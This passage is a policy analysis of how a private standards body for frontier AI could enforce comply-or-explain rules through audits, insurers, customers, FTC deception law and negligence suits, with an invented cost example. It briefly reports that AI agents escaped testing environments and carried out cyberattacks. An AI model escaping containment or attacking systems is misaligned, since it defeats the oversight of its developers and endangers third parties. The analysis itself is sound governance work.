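A private body could also write standards for auditors instead of developers. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim et al., 2024) argues that writing separate audit standards is not enough, because separate standards multiply and go out of date. It proposes a permanent board to write and revise the standards, and audits that cover the whole process of developing a model. Such a board would affect a developer only if someone required an audit or the developer agreed to one. It would still help with comply-or-explain, because two developers' explanations would be hard to compare if their auditors used different methods.

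Developers could instead take their recommendations to an established standards committee, INCITS, the American committee for information technology standards. The American National Standards Institute, a private organisation, accredits it. INCITS standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding, but a developer could promise in its safety framework to follow one or explain why not. The main advantage over SAFA would be that the companies bound by the standard would not control the committee. The disadvantage is that INCITS works by consensus, which takes time, and Roberts and Ziosi's interviews suggest that traditional standards bodies already struggle to keep up with AI.

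### What the White House accord requires companies to report

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes a voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" between the White House and leading AI companies. This is probably the White House accord of 29 September 2026, since press accounts of the accord describe the same arrangements, but the different names leave some doubt. President Trump signed the accord with six technology companies, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (September 2026).

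Each company has to set up strong internal controls over its models and give an internal team the authority to make them work. It must also hire an outside auditor to check the controls and the team, and appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee the team and evaluate the auditor's reports. The company chooses the auditor, which doesn't need a government licence.

The companies' main duty to report is internal. The Cato Institute describes the auditor's reports as going to a committee of the company's own board, and mentions neither the public nor an outside standards body. The company also doesn't have to compare its controls with a common set of recommendations. The document leaves open who would decide whether controls were "robust", although the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might act against a company that broke its public promise.

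A standards body could make these audits far more useful to outsiders by publishing recommendations on internal controls. Each auditor could then list the company's departures from them, and the company could publish its reasons. The auditors and board committees would already be in place, so this would add little cost.

The Ditchley Foundation announced the ten Dumfries House Principles at Buckingham Palace on 4 December, after discussions with AI companies that began at a meeting called by King Charles in September (*Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI*, 2026). The foundation says their aim "is not to prescribe a regulatory system". According to Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026), they contain no reporting requirement and no company has formally signed them. A company could therefore ignore a principle without having to tell anyone.

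| Proposal or agreement | Status of its rules | Supervisor | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Undecided | None under the reported plan | Planned, with no confirmed launch |
| Hassabis's standards body | Testing voluntary at first, then mandatory; other practices advisory | Federal government | Proposal |
| Thomas's self-regulatory organisation | Mandatory | New agency built from part of CAISI | Proposal that needs legislation |
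| White House accord | Voluntary promises, with outside audits | Unclear, possibly the FTC | Signed |
| Dumfries House Principles | Advisory | None | Published, without signatures |

### Will members write standards they already meet?

A standards body that depends on its members has a reason to recommend only what they already do, because every member could then report full compliance without changing anything. Thomas expects that even a supervised organisation, if left alone, would write one set of rules to satisfy the law and then stop.

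His main answer is to limit the industry's control of the board. Independent members would outnumber industry members by two or three, much as FINRA's board has 12 public and 10 industry governors. Developers would elect the industry members together instead of having one seat each. A new independent member would need a majority from both groups, so neither could fill the board with its allies. A charge on companies that supply computing power would fund the body, so no single developer could threaten to cut off its money.

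The supervising agency would press the organisation to write demanding rules. It could ask for a rule on a particular subject by a deadline, and write its own if the organisation's response was inadequate. Thomas also expects members to want strict enforcement against their rivals, because each rule costs some developers more than others. This argument is weaker, because competing developers can still share an interest in avoiding an expensive test, especially if all of them would have to pay for it.

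SAFA could copy the independent majority and the elections, but under the reported plan it would have no supervisor to write a rule when its members refused. The threat of an imposed rule would have to come from legislators. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that in November 2026 experts advising California's governor recommended that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent safety testing. California has also passed a law creating a registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, which could compete with SAFA's own list of qualifications.

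A comply-or-explain rule makes it easier to write demanding standards, because a member that loses the vote can still depart from the recommendation. Sir Win Bischoff made this argument for the British code. But members would still have to publish their departures, and some would prefer a weaker recommendation to an embarrassing explanation.

SAFA could start by taking its recommendations from the best provisions in existing safety frameworks. On Stelling and colleagues' scale, a company that adopted all of these provisions would score about three times the median, so most members would have to improve their policies or explain themselves. Nobody could call the recommendations impossible, since at least one developer would already have adopted each of them. SAFA could also publish how many members already met each draft recommendation, so that readers could see which ones required nothing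 new.

### Shutting out rivals

Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, accused the largest American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, two days before OpenAI confirmed its talks with Google and Anthropic. He wrote that the dispute was over who writes the rules, who can take part and whose interests they protect. Cohere has its own interest in the dispute, since its safety framework scored lowest of the twelve that Stelling and colleagues assessed. But the complaint is serious, because rules that are easy for Google to follow can be very hard for a company with a fraction of its staff.

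Hassabis would exempt any model below the frontier. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"* argues that this avoids the charge that large companies want to hold back smaller ones. The exemption protects most startups and university researchers, but a startup that builds a frontier model will come under rules its largest competitors helped to write, just as it begins to threaten them. Thomas would instead let startups that develop new models join early enough to have a say. His approach answers Gomez's complaint better, as long as membership costs little compared with training.

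Who defines a frontier model matters for the same reason. According to 李, SAFA would write the standards and benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation. Its founders could set the threshold low enough to burden a rival, or high enough to exclude some of their own models. Thomas has the supervisor set the threshold because he expects established developers to use that power to their advantage. Without a supervisor, SAFA could let the independent members of its board set it.

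Open-weight developers, which publish the weights of their models, face more risk from a common standard. Meta and many of these developers would probably not be part of SAFA's first evaluations, though its standards could cover them later if their models became capable enough. By then, the recommendations might have been designed for closed models. For example, OpenAI could easily follow a recommendation that developers be able to withdraw a dangerous model within 24 hours, but a company that had already published its weights could not.

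A mandatory rule would prevent that company from releasing the model, whereas a comply-or-explain rule would let it release the model and explain that it had tested it for longer because it could never take it back. This is an advantage, but the company would have to report the same departure for every model, and customers might wrongly conclude that open models were less safe. The body should therefore include an alternative for open-weight models in such recommendations, and have open-weight developers help to write it. Hassabis's board would include representatives of these developers, but Thomas would make companies that deploy open-weight models follow the supervisor's rules without taking part in the organisation.

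### Competition law

American competition law prohibits agreements between rivals that unreasonably restrict trade. Safety standards can come close to this. If three competitors promise not to release a model until it has had 20 days of testing, they also limit how quickly each can bring a product to market. Amodei asked for a narrow exemption that would let leading developers coordinate on safety. According to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson replied that he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that wanted exemptions while lobbying for new rules, and warned that people could see this as "moat digging".

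Ferguson has good reason to worry about a general exemption. Hassabis wants his standards body to be able to coordinate a slowdown among leading developers if necessary. A slowdown might prevent a disaster, but it would also protect the companies that were ahead when it began. Thomas wants Congress to write an exception for safety coordination into the law that creates the self-regulatory organisation. A government agency would then supervise the companies' agreements, making it harder for them to use safety as an excuse to divide up the market.

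A comply-or-explain rule should raise fewer problems, because each developer decides for itself how to test and when to release, and agrees only to disclose what it did. Whether that would satisfy a court depends on how the body behaves, since members could still pressure a competitor to delay a launch or use the explanations to coordinate. If a developer told other members in March that it planned to cut testing short and release in April, they could adjust their plans to match. Each developer should therefore publish its explanation to everyone at the same time, on the day of release.

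The body could reduce the risk further by letting any developer use the standard without joining, charging them no more than the cost of providing it, and publishing the reasons for each recommendation. Rivals could then show when a recommendation had no safety purpose. These measures would not replace legal advice, and a body that also wanted to coordinate slowdowns would probably still need an exemption.

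### An illustrative clause

The following clause is an illustration and does not come from any existing or proposed body's rules. It assumes the standard has an annex listing the severe risks developers must consider.

> "A member must follow each recommendation in this standard or publish an explanation of every material departure. Each member decides for itself whether to depart. A departure is material if learning of it could change a decision by a customer, a government or a member of the public whom the model might affect. Small departures can be material in combination. If a reasonable reader could conclude that the member has departed from a recommendation, the member must treat this as a departure. The explanation must give (a) the number of the recommendation; (b) the exact departure, in figures where possible; (c) the reason, and why the member rejected the obvious alternative;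 (d) the effect on each severe risk in the annex, or a statement that the member does not know it; (e) what the member did instead, and which risks this reduces; (f) the date on which the departure will end or the member will reconsider it; and (g) the name of the person who approved it. The member must publish the explanation on the day it releases the model and must not share it with other members earlier. It may remove a passage only if an independent auditor confirms that publication would be dangerous, and it must mark the gap and state what kind of information it has removed. If a member claims to have followed a recommendation, it must publish the facts that show this, such as how many working days outside testers had with the final model. The edition of the standard in force when outside testing was due to begin applies to the whole release."

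## What could enforce the rule without a statute

A standards body could adopt the illustrative clause tomorrow, but a member that ignored it would not be breaking any law designed to enforce it. The argument that developers would follow it anyway has four premises:

1. Developers will join the body and stay in it.
2. Someone will detect the departures they don't disclose.
3. Readers can judge the explanations they publish.
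4. Readers can impose a cost on a developer that exceeds its gain from departing.

The argument needs all four. If nobody detects hidden departures, for instance, a developer can avoid the other penalties by keeping quiet.

### Joining and staying

The best reason to expect developers to join is that one company's accident can hurt all of them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an incident like the Three Mile Island nuclear accident can set back a whole industry, including its safer companies. A careful developer therefore gains if a common standard also binds its careless competitors. Joining also commits a developer to fairly little, since a member can still depart from any recommendation. The Information reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already plan to set up a body without government oversight.

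However, the developers with the weakest precautions have the most to lose by joining. The Cato Institute asks what would happen if a new frontier developer that had never signed the White House accord ignored its standard. A private body would face the same problem. Meta refused to sign the European Code of Practice even though a regulator backed it.

Members can also leave, and are most likely to when an explanation would be most embarrassing. The body could require a year's notice and keep the duty to explain in force for any model whose testing had already begun. It could write these terms into a membership contract, but it might recover little from a developer that broke them, because it would struggle to prove it had lost money.

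### Detecting undisclosed departures

Some departures are easy to detect because outsiders take part in the work. Testers, for example, would know if a developer overstated how long they had with a model. But according to Brundage and colleagues, evaluators usually work under confidential contracts and depend on the developer's goodwill for access to its next model. The standard should therefore require developers to let testers confirm basic facts such as dates.

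Other departures happen entirely inside the company. Testers cannot see whether managers overruled the safety team or whether engineers changed the model after testing. An external auditor with enough access could find out. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ in how much auditors see and how much they rely on the company's word. Miles Brundage used to work on policy at OpenAI and later founded AVERI, a non-profit that promotes independent audits (Kahn 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*).

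At AAL-1, the auditor usually spends a few weeks on one system. It can query several versions of the model, turn safety filters on and off, read a limited number of internal documents and interview key staff. It accepts most of what the company says without verifying it. It might notice that the company's documents contradict its published policy, but not that employees ignored the documents. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risks among the first audits at this level.

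An AAL-2 audit takes months. The auditor reads release checklists and decision records, repeats a sample of the company's own tests, and interviews staff in several departments. It also checks that the model it examined is the one customers use. At AAL-3, the auditor stays for years, has full access to every model, and can examine any decision. At AAL-4, auditors assume that the company may be trying to deceive them. Several independent teams would inspect sites without warning and use records that nobody could alter undetected.

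| Level | Typical length | Rough cost | Undisclosed departure it could reveal | Undisclosed departure it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Internal documents omit a promised safeguard | Staff skip a test that the documents describe |
| AAL-2 | Months | $1 million or more | The released model differs from the tested one | The company uses an unlisted model internally |
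| AAL-3 | Years | Several million dollars a year | The company hides a major training run | The company tampers with the auditor's monitoring |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | The company hides a small training run | The company uses an entirely new method of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues estimated these costs and call the estimates very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. A comply-or-explain rule probably needs AAL-2, because an auditor that relies on the company's account of its testing can do little to check that account. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might become possible in 2027 if investment began soon.

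Qualified auditors are also scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialist organisations have only a few hundred full-time staff evaluating the safety of frontier AI. Many people who could do the work are employees of the companies that need auditing.

### Who pays the auditor

Charities and the developers themselves pay for most outside assessments of AI. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, objects that a developer that picks and pays its own verifier will look for a lenient one. He compares this to how companies issuing securities shopped around for good credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Weil is criticising proposals in which a government would license the verifiers, but his objection is even stronger against a purely private system, in which no government could revoke a lenient verifier's licence.

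Defenders of private verification often cite Underwriters Laboratories, whose safety mark people trust even though manufacturers pay for its tests. Weil replies that someone who buys a toaster is usually the person it might burn, so customers want honest testing. But much of the risk from frontier AI falls on people who never chose to use it. He adds that the laboratory began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who lost money when buildings burned.

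Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, receive the same fee whatever they find, and avoid depending heavily on one client. Other industries often limit one client's share of an auditor's annual fees to 10% or 15%, but a firm that specialises in frontier AI may have too few possible clients to stay below that limit. At AAL-3, Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the developer to pay the auditor.

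They mention insurers, large customers and an industry levy as possible sources of money, but do not recommend one. A levy seems the most practical for a private standards body. The body could collect it from every member in advance and assign the auditors itself, so that no developer could dismiss an auditor for being strict. The auditors would still depend on the industry as a whole, which might prefer lenient audits.

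### Judging the explanations

Only a few readers need to understand an explanation in depth. Safety researchers, insurers and the security teams of large customers could study it, and others could rely on their conclusions. The seven compulsory items would also help less expert readers. Someone who cannot assess a test for biological weapons risks can still see that one developer completed 50 of 120 planned tests and another completed them all.

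But even experts may lack the information they need. Brundage and colleagues argue that outsiders cannot judge how far to trust a developer from published information alone, because many important details are confidential. They also find that developers and evaluators rarely publish substantive threat models, which describe who might misuse a system and how. Without one, a reader might learn that a filter blocks 95% of dangerous questions but not know whether answers to the other 5% would be enough to build a weapon.

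An auditor's opinion can fill some of these gaps, but readers may expect too much of it. In financial auditing, the public tends to think an audit guarantees there is no fraud, while auditors promise much less. Each published opinion should therefore state its assurance level and what the auditor did not check.

Some disputes are also about values. In the earlier example, a developer released a partly tested model because switching off the old one would have disrupted emergency call centres. Experts can estimate the risks, but they have no special authority to decide how much danger to strangers is acceptable. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026; Clark works at Anthropic) calls this kind of problem a "democratic deficit", because relying on industry standards leaves such choices to people who are not accountable to voters. It proposes that governments set the required outcomes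 and make companies buy oversight from licensed private regulators. That plan needs legislation, whereas a private comply-or-explain rule can only make the developer's choice visible.

### Expulsion and public censure

Readers who recognise a bad explanation still need a way to penalise the developer for it. The standards body could publicly censure the developer or expel it, and an expelled developer could no longer advertise its membership. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI has not yet imposed either penalty.

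A developer expelled from the body no longer has to explain anything, and a body with only a few large members would hesitate to lose one member's fees. Censure seems more useful, especially if customers or insurers have agreed in advance to act on it.

### Customers and governments as buyers

A bank buying an AI model could require the developer, in its contract, to follow the standard or explain any departure before the bank installs the model. If the developer did neither, the bank could cancel the contract or sue. The comply-or-explain rule would then be legally binding between the two companies without any AI statute. Brundage told Kahn that large business customers might demand audits, though this was a prediction rather than a description of an existing case.

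Governments could put the same term in their contracts. Brundage and colleagues recommend audit requirements in public procurement, with the strictest ones for areas such as health and defence. But some developers sell little or nothing to governments or businesses. Safe Superintelligence, for example, does not prioritise releasing products, so a customer's threat to leave would have little effect.

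A government could also use its buying power to punish a company for unrelated reasons. The Cato Institute cites Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon as evidence that wide discretion over sanctions is "ripe for abuse". A published contract term that applied to every supplier would leave officials less discretion.

### Insurers

An insurer that covers the harm a model causes has its own money at stake when it judges an explanation. It could charge more if testers had five days instead of 20, or refuse to renew the policy until they finished. Weil expects insurers to charge more when a risk is hard to assess, which would reward developers for disclosing useful information.

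Insurers already cover some AI risks. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and Lloyd's underwriters back policies that cover losses from chatbot errors. Other insurers are moving towards excluding AI-related harm from their ordinary policies, according to Brundage and colleagues.

Insurance is weakest for the most severe accidents. Weil notes that a premium will barely reflect a very unlikely catastrophe that would cost more than the insurer could pay. Developers also have little reason to buy cover for claims that would bankrupt them anyway. He therefore wants the law to require insurance and hold insurers liable for false risk assessments, with continued public oversight of extreme risks. Without such a law, a developer that disliked an insurer's conditions could decline to buy cover.

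### Investors and securities disclosure

Venture-capital firms and other large investors could demand an audit before putting money into a developer. Shareholders in a listed company can also sell their shares or vote against directors. In January 2026 Kahn wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly preparing to go public. He suggested that if they did so without an audit of their models' risks, they could face shareholder lawsuits or action by the Securities and Exchange Commission if an accident then caused their share price to fall sharply. A false claim to have followed a testing standard would presumably strengthen such a case.

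Securities law protects investors from misleading information, but it does not protect the public from dangerous models. A developer could honestly tell shareholders that it had cut testing to reach the market before a competitor, and they might approve. British shareholders tolerated Morrison's departures from the governance code while its business did well, and AI investors could do the same for a developer that was growing fast.

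### Staff and reputation

Employees often know about a departure from a standard before outsiders do. They can refuse to sign a misleading statement, resign or warn the public. Kahn reports that AVERI has received donations from current and former employees of frontier developers. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* quotes a former Anthropic researcher's warning that AI could become "smart enough to kill us". These examples show that some staff are willing to act on their concerns, but neither involves a developer having to explain a particular departure.

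Staff may have reasons not to speak out. Brundage and colleagues note that many experts own shares in frontier developers, so a damaging disclosure could cost them money. Someone who resigns also loses access to information about the next model. The standards body could offer staff a confidential reporting channel, but it could not protect them from dismissal the way a whistleblower law can.

Bad publicity can make it harder for a developer to attract customers and recruits, and can lead politicians to take an interest. OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their AI agents had escaped testing environments and carried out cyberattacks, and the incidents added to calls for government action. But publicity can also hurt developers that are honest about their problems. Brundage and colleagues warn that a media backlash against reported incidents could lead developers to obscure safety information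 and outside assessors to soften their criticism.

### Misleading claims

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that deceives its customers, whatever it sells. Its usual test is whether a claim is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer in a way that affects their decisions, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement*. Omitting an important fact can also count as deception. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* reports that in July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement under which AI products are not exempt from these rules.

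A developer might state on its website that it follows the standard or explains any departure, then give testers five days instead of 20 without explaining why. Its statement would be false, and the FTC could act if the statement was likely to affect customers' decisions. Like a promise in a Californian safety framework, the statement would make the duty to explain enforceable, but not the recommendation itself.

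Lawyers have argued that the FTC could enforce AI safety promises. *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* made this argument about the White House commitments four days after the first companies signed them in July 2023. Outside AI safety, the FTC has brought cases against GoodRx and BetterHelp, which allegedly shared people's data for advertising after promising to keep it confidential (MediaPost, *FTC Warns AI Companies To Keep Privacy Promises*).

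On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reported that the investigation covered possible unfair or deceptive acts. Keith's *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (2026) reported that the FTC did not say at the time whether it had found any violations. The FTC has since sent OpenAI and Anthropic subpoenas of more than 50 pages each, asking about safety incidents, safeguards and marketing, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*.

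Deception law is of little use if a developer makes no specific promise, so the standards body should require every member to publish a promise to follow the standard or explain why it hasn't. Even then, the FTC might struggle to show that an unfinished test for biological weapons risks mattered to someone who bought a coding assistant. The agency also chooses which cases to bring, although state attorneys general can act under their states' consumer protection laws. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that eight of them sued OpenAI the day before the FTC's subpoenas became public.

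### Negligence

Someone harmed by a model could sue its developer for negligence, which broadly means failing to take reasonable care. The claimant could cite an industry standard as evidence of what careful developers do, and a developer that had followed the standard could cite it in its defence. Either argument could fail, since a court might decide that a particular departure from the standard was sensible or that the whole industry had been careless.

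The Cato Institute suggests that courts could eventually treat the White House accord as an industry custom. If the same happened to a private standard, it might influence cases against developers that never joined the standards body. But until courts ruled on the question, developers would not know how much weight a judge would give the standard.

The claimant would also have to show that the departure caused the harm. If a developer cut testing from 20 days to five, the claimant might need to show that another 15 days would probably have revealed the fault and led the developer to fix it. This could be very difficult if a criminal had misused the model or nobody fully understood why it had failed.

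### How candour could be used against a developer

A candid explanation could help a claimant prove their case. In the five-day example, the developer admitted that its evidence on misalignment was weak and that its head of evaluation had thought five days was too short. If the model later hurt someone, the claimant's lawyer could read the admission to the jury. If the developer had published nothing, the lawyer would have to find the evidence.

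Concealment also carries a legal risk. A plaintiff in an American lawsuit can usually demand relevant internal documents, and an email about cutting the tests short would look worse beside a public claim of full compliance. The developer might then also face a deception case. But a company that expects nobody to sue may prefer to take that risk.

A limited legal protection could stop claimants from using a developer's explanation as proof of negligence. They could still use testing records and witnesses to show what the developer had done. The developer would lose the protection if its explanation was false or incomplete, or if the release was reckless.

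A private standards body could not give this protection on its own, because its standards do not bind courts. Customers could agree to limits in their contracts, but a third party harmed by the model would not have agreed to them. The protection would require legislation or a change in how courts handle evidence.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a much broader protection. Developers that accepted oversight from a government-authorised private body would be protected from certain lawsuits over their customers' misuse of models. Weil objects that a liability shield encourages a developer to do only what earns the shield, even if other precautions would reduce the risk more. Brundage and colleagues warn against granting a broad shield in return for shallow audits. Protecting only the explanation would avoid much of this problem,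 because the developer would remain liable for the harm.

### An invented example

Suppose delaying a release by a month to finish testing would cost a developer $40 million. The developer could release the model on time and either explain the departure from the standard or conceal it. If someone discovered a concealed departure, the developer would lose $200 million in cancelled contracts, legal costs and higher insurance premiums. An honest explanation would cost $15 million if readers reacted mildly and $60 million if they reacted strongly.

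All the figures in this example are invented. The cost of concealment is the $200 million penalty multiplied by the chance of detection.

| Chance of detection | Readers' reaction | Comply | Disclose | Conceal | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Mild | $40 million | $15 million | $10 million | Conceal |
| 5% | Strong | $40 million | $60 million | $10 million | Conceal |
| 25% | Mild | $40 million | $15 million | $50 million | Disclose |
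| 25% | Strong | $40 million | $60 million | $50 million | Comply |

If the chance of detection is 5%, punishing honest explanations more severely only gives the developer another reason to hide its departure, but at 25% it makes the developer complete the tests. A standards body should therefore make concealment risky before it encourages customers and insurers to react strongly to explanations. A $1 million audit that raised the chance of detection from 5% to 25% would be cheap compared with the costs in this example.

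Suppose $25 million of the $60 million cost of disclosure came from the use of the explanation in lawsuits, and a legal protection removed that cost. Disclosure would then cost $35 million, less than compliance. With a 25% chance of detection, the developer would stop completing the tests and explain why, but with a 5% chance it would still conceal the departure.

The protection would be more useful if delay cost $100 million, because the developer would then depart from the recommendation either way. With protection, it would disclose the departure if the chance of detection exceeded 17.5%, rather than 30% without it. The protection helps most when a developer was never going to comply, and it can backfire when fear of an embarrassing explanation would have made the developer finish the tests.

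Real managers would not know these figures. Some would complete the tests because they thought it was right, and others would underestimate the chance of an employee exposing them. But the example shows why a developer may hide a departure even if the eventual penalty is five times the cost of compliance.

### Harm to people outside the market

The developer in this example counted only its own costs. Suppose the shorter testing period also added a one-in-1,000 chance of an accident that would do $100 billion of harm to other people. The expected harm is $100 million, so society would be better off with the $40 million delay. But if the developer could pay at most $20 billion before going bankrupt, its expected liability would be only $20 million, even if courts always made it pay as much as it could. Releasing early would still be profitable because that is less than the cost of the delay.

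Most of the victims might have no contract with the developer, no shares to sell and no insurance that covered the harm. They could also live in another country. Customers might remain satisfied with a model that worked well for them, even if it helped a criminal attack someone else. Deception law would also be a poor fit, because the victims might never have seen or relied on the developer's claims.

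Weil suggests two ways to make developers take more account of such harm. After a near miss, courts could award punitive damages based on the catastrophe that the developer's practices nearly caused. Developers could also share the cost of a catastrophe caused by any one of them, much as American nuclear operators share the cost of a severe reactor accident. Members of a standards body could agree by contract to share costs on a smaller scale, through a compensation fund open to claims from people outside the industry. Each member would then have a financial reason to read the others' explanations carefully. But the developers most likely to cause an accident could refuse to join, and no private fund could cover the largest losses.
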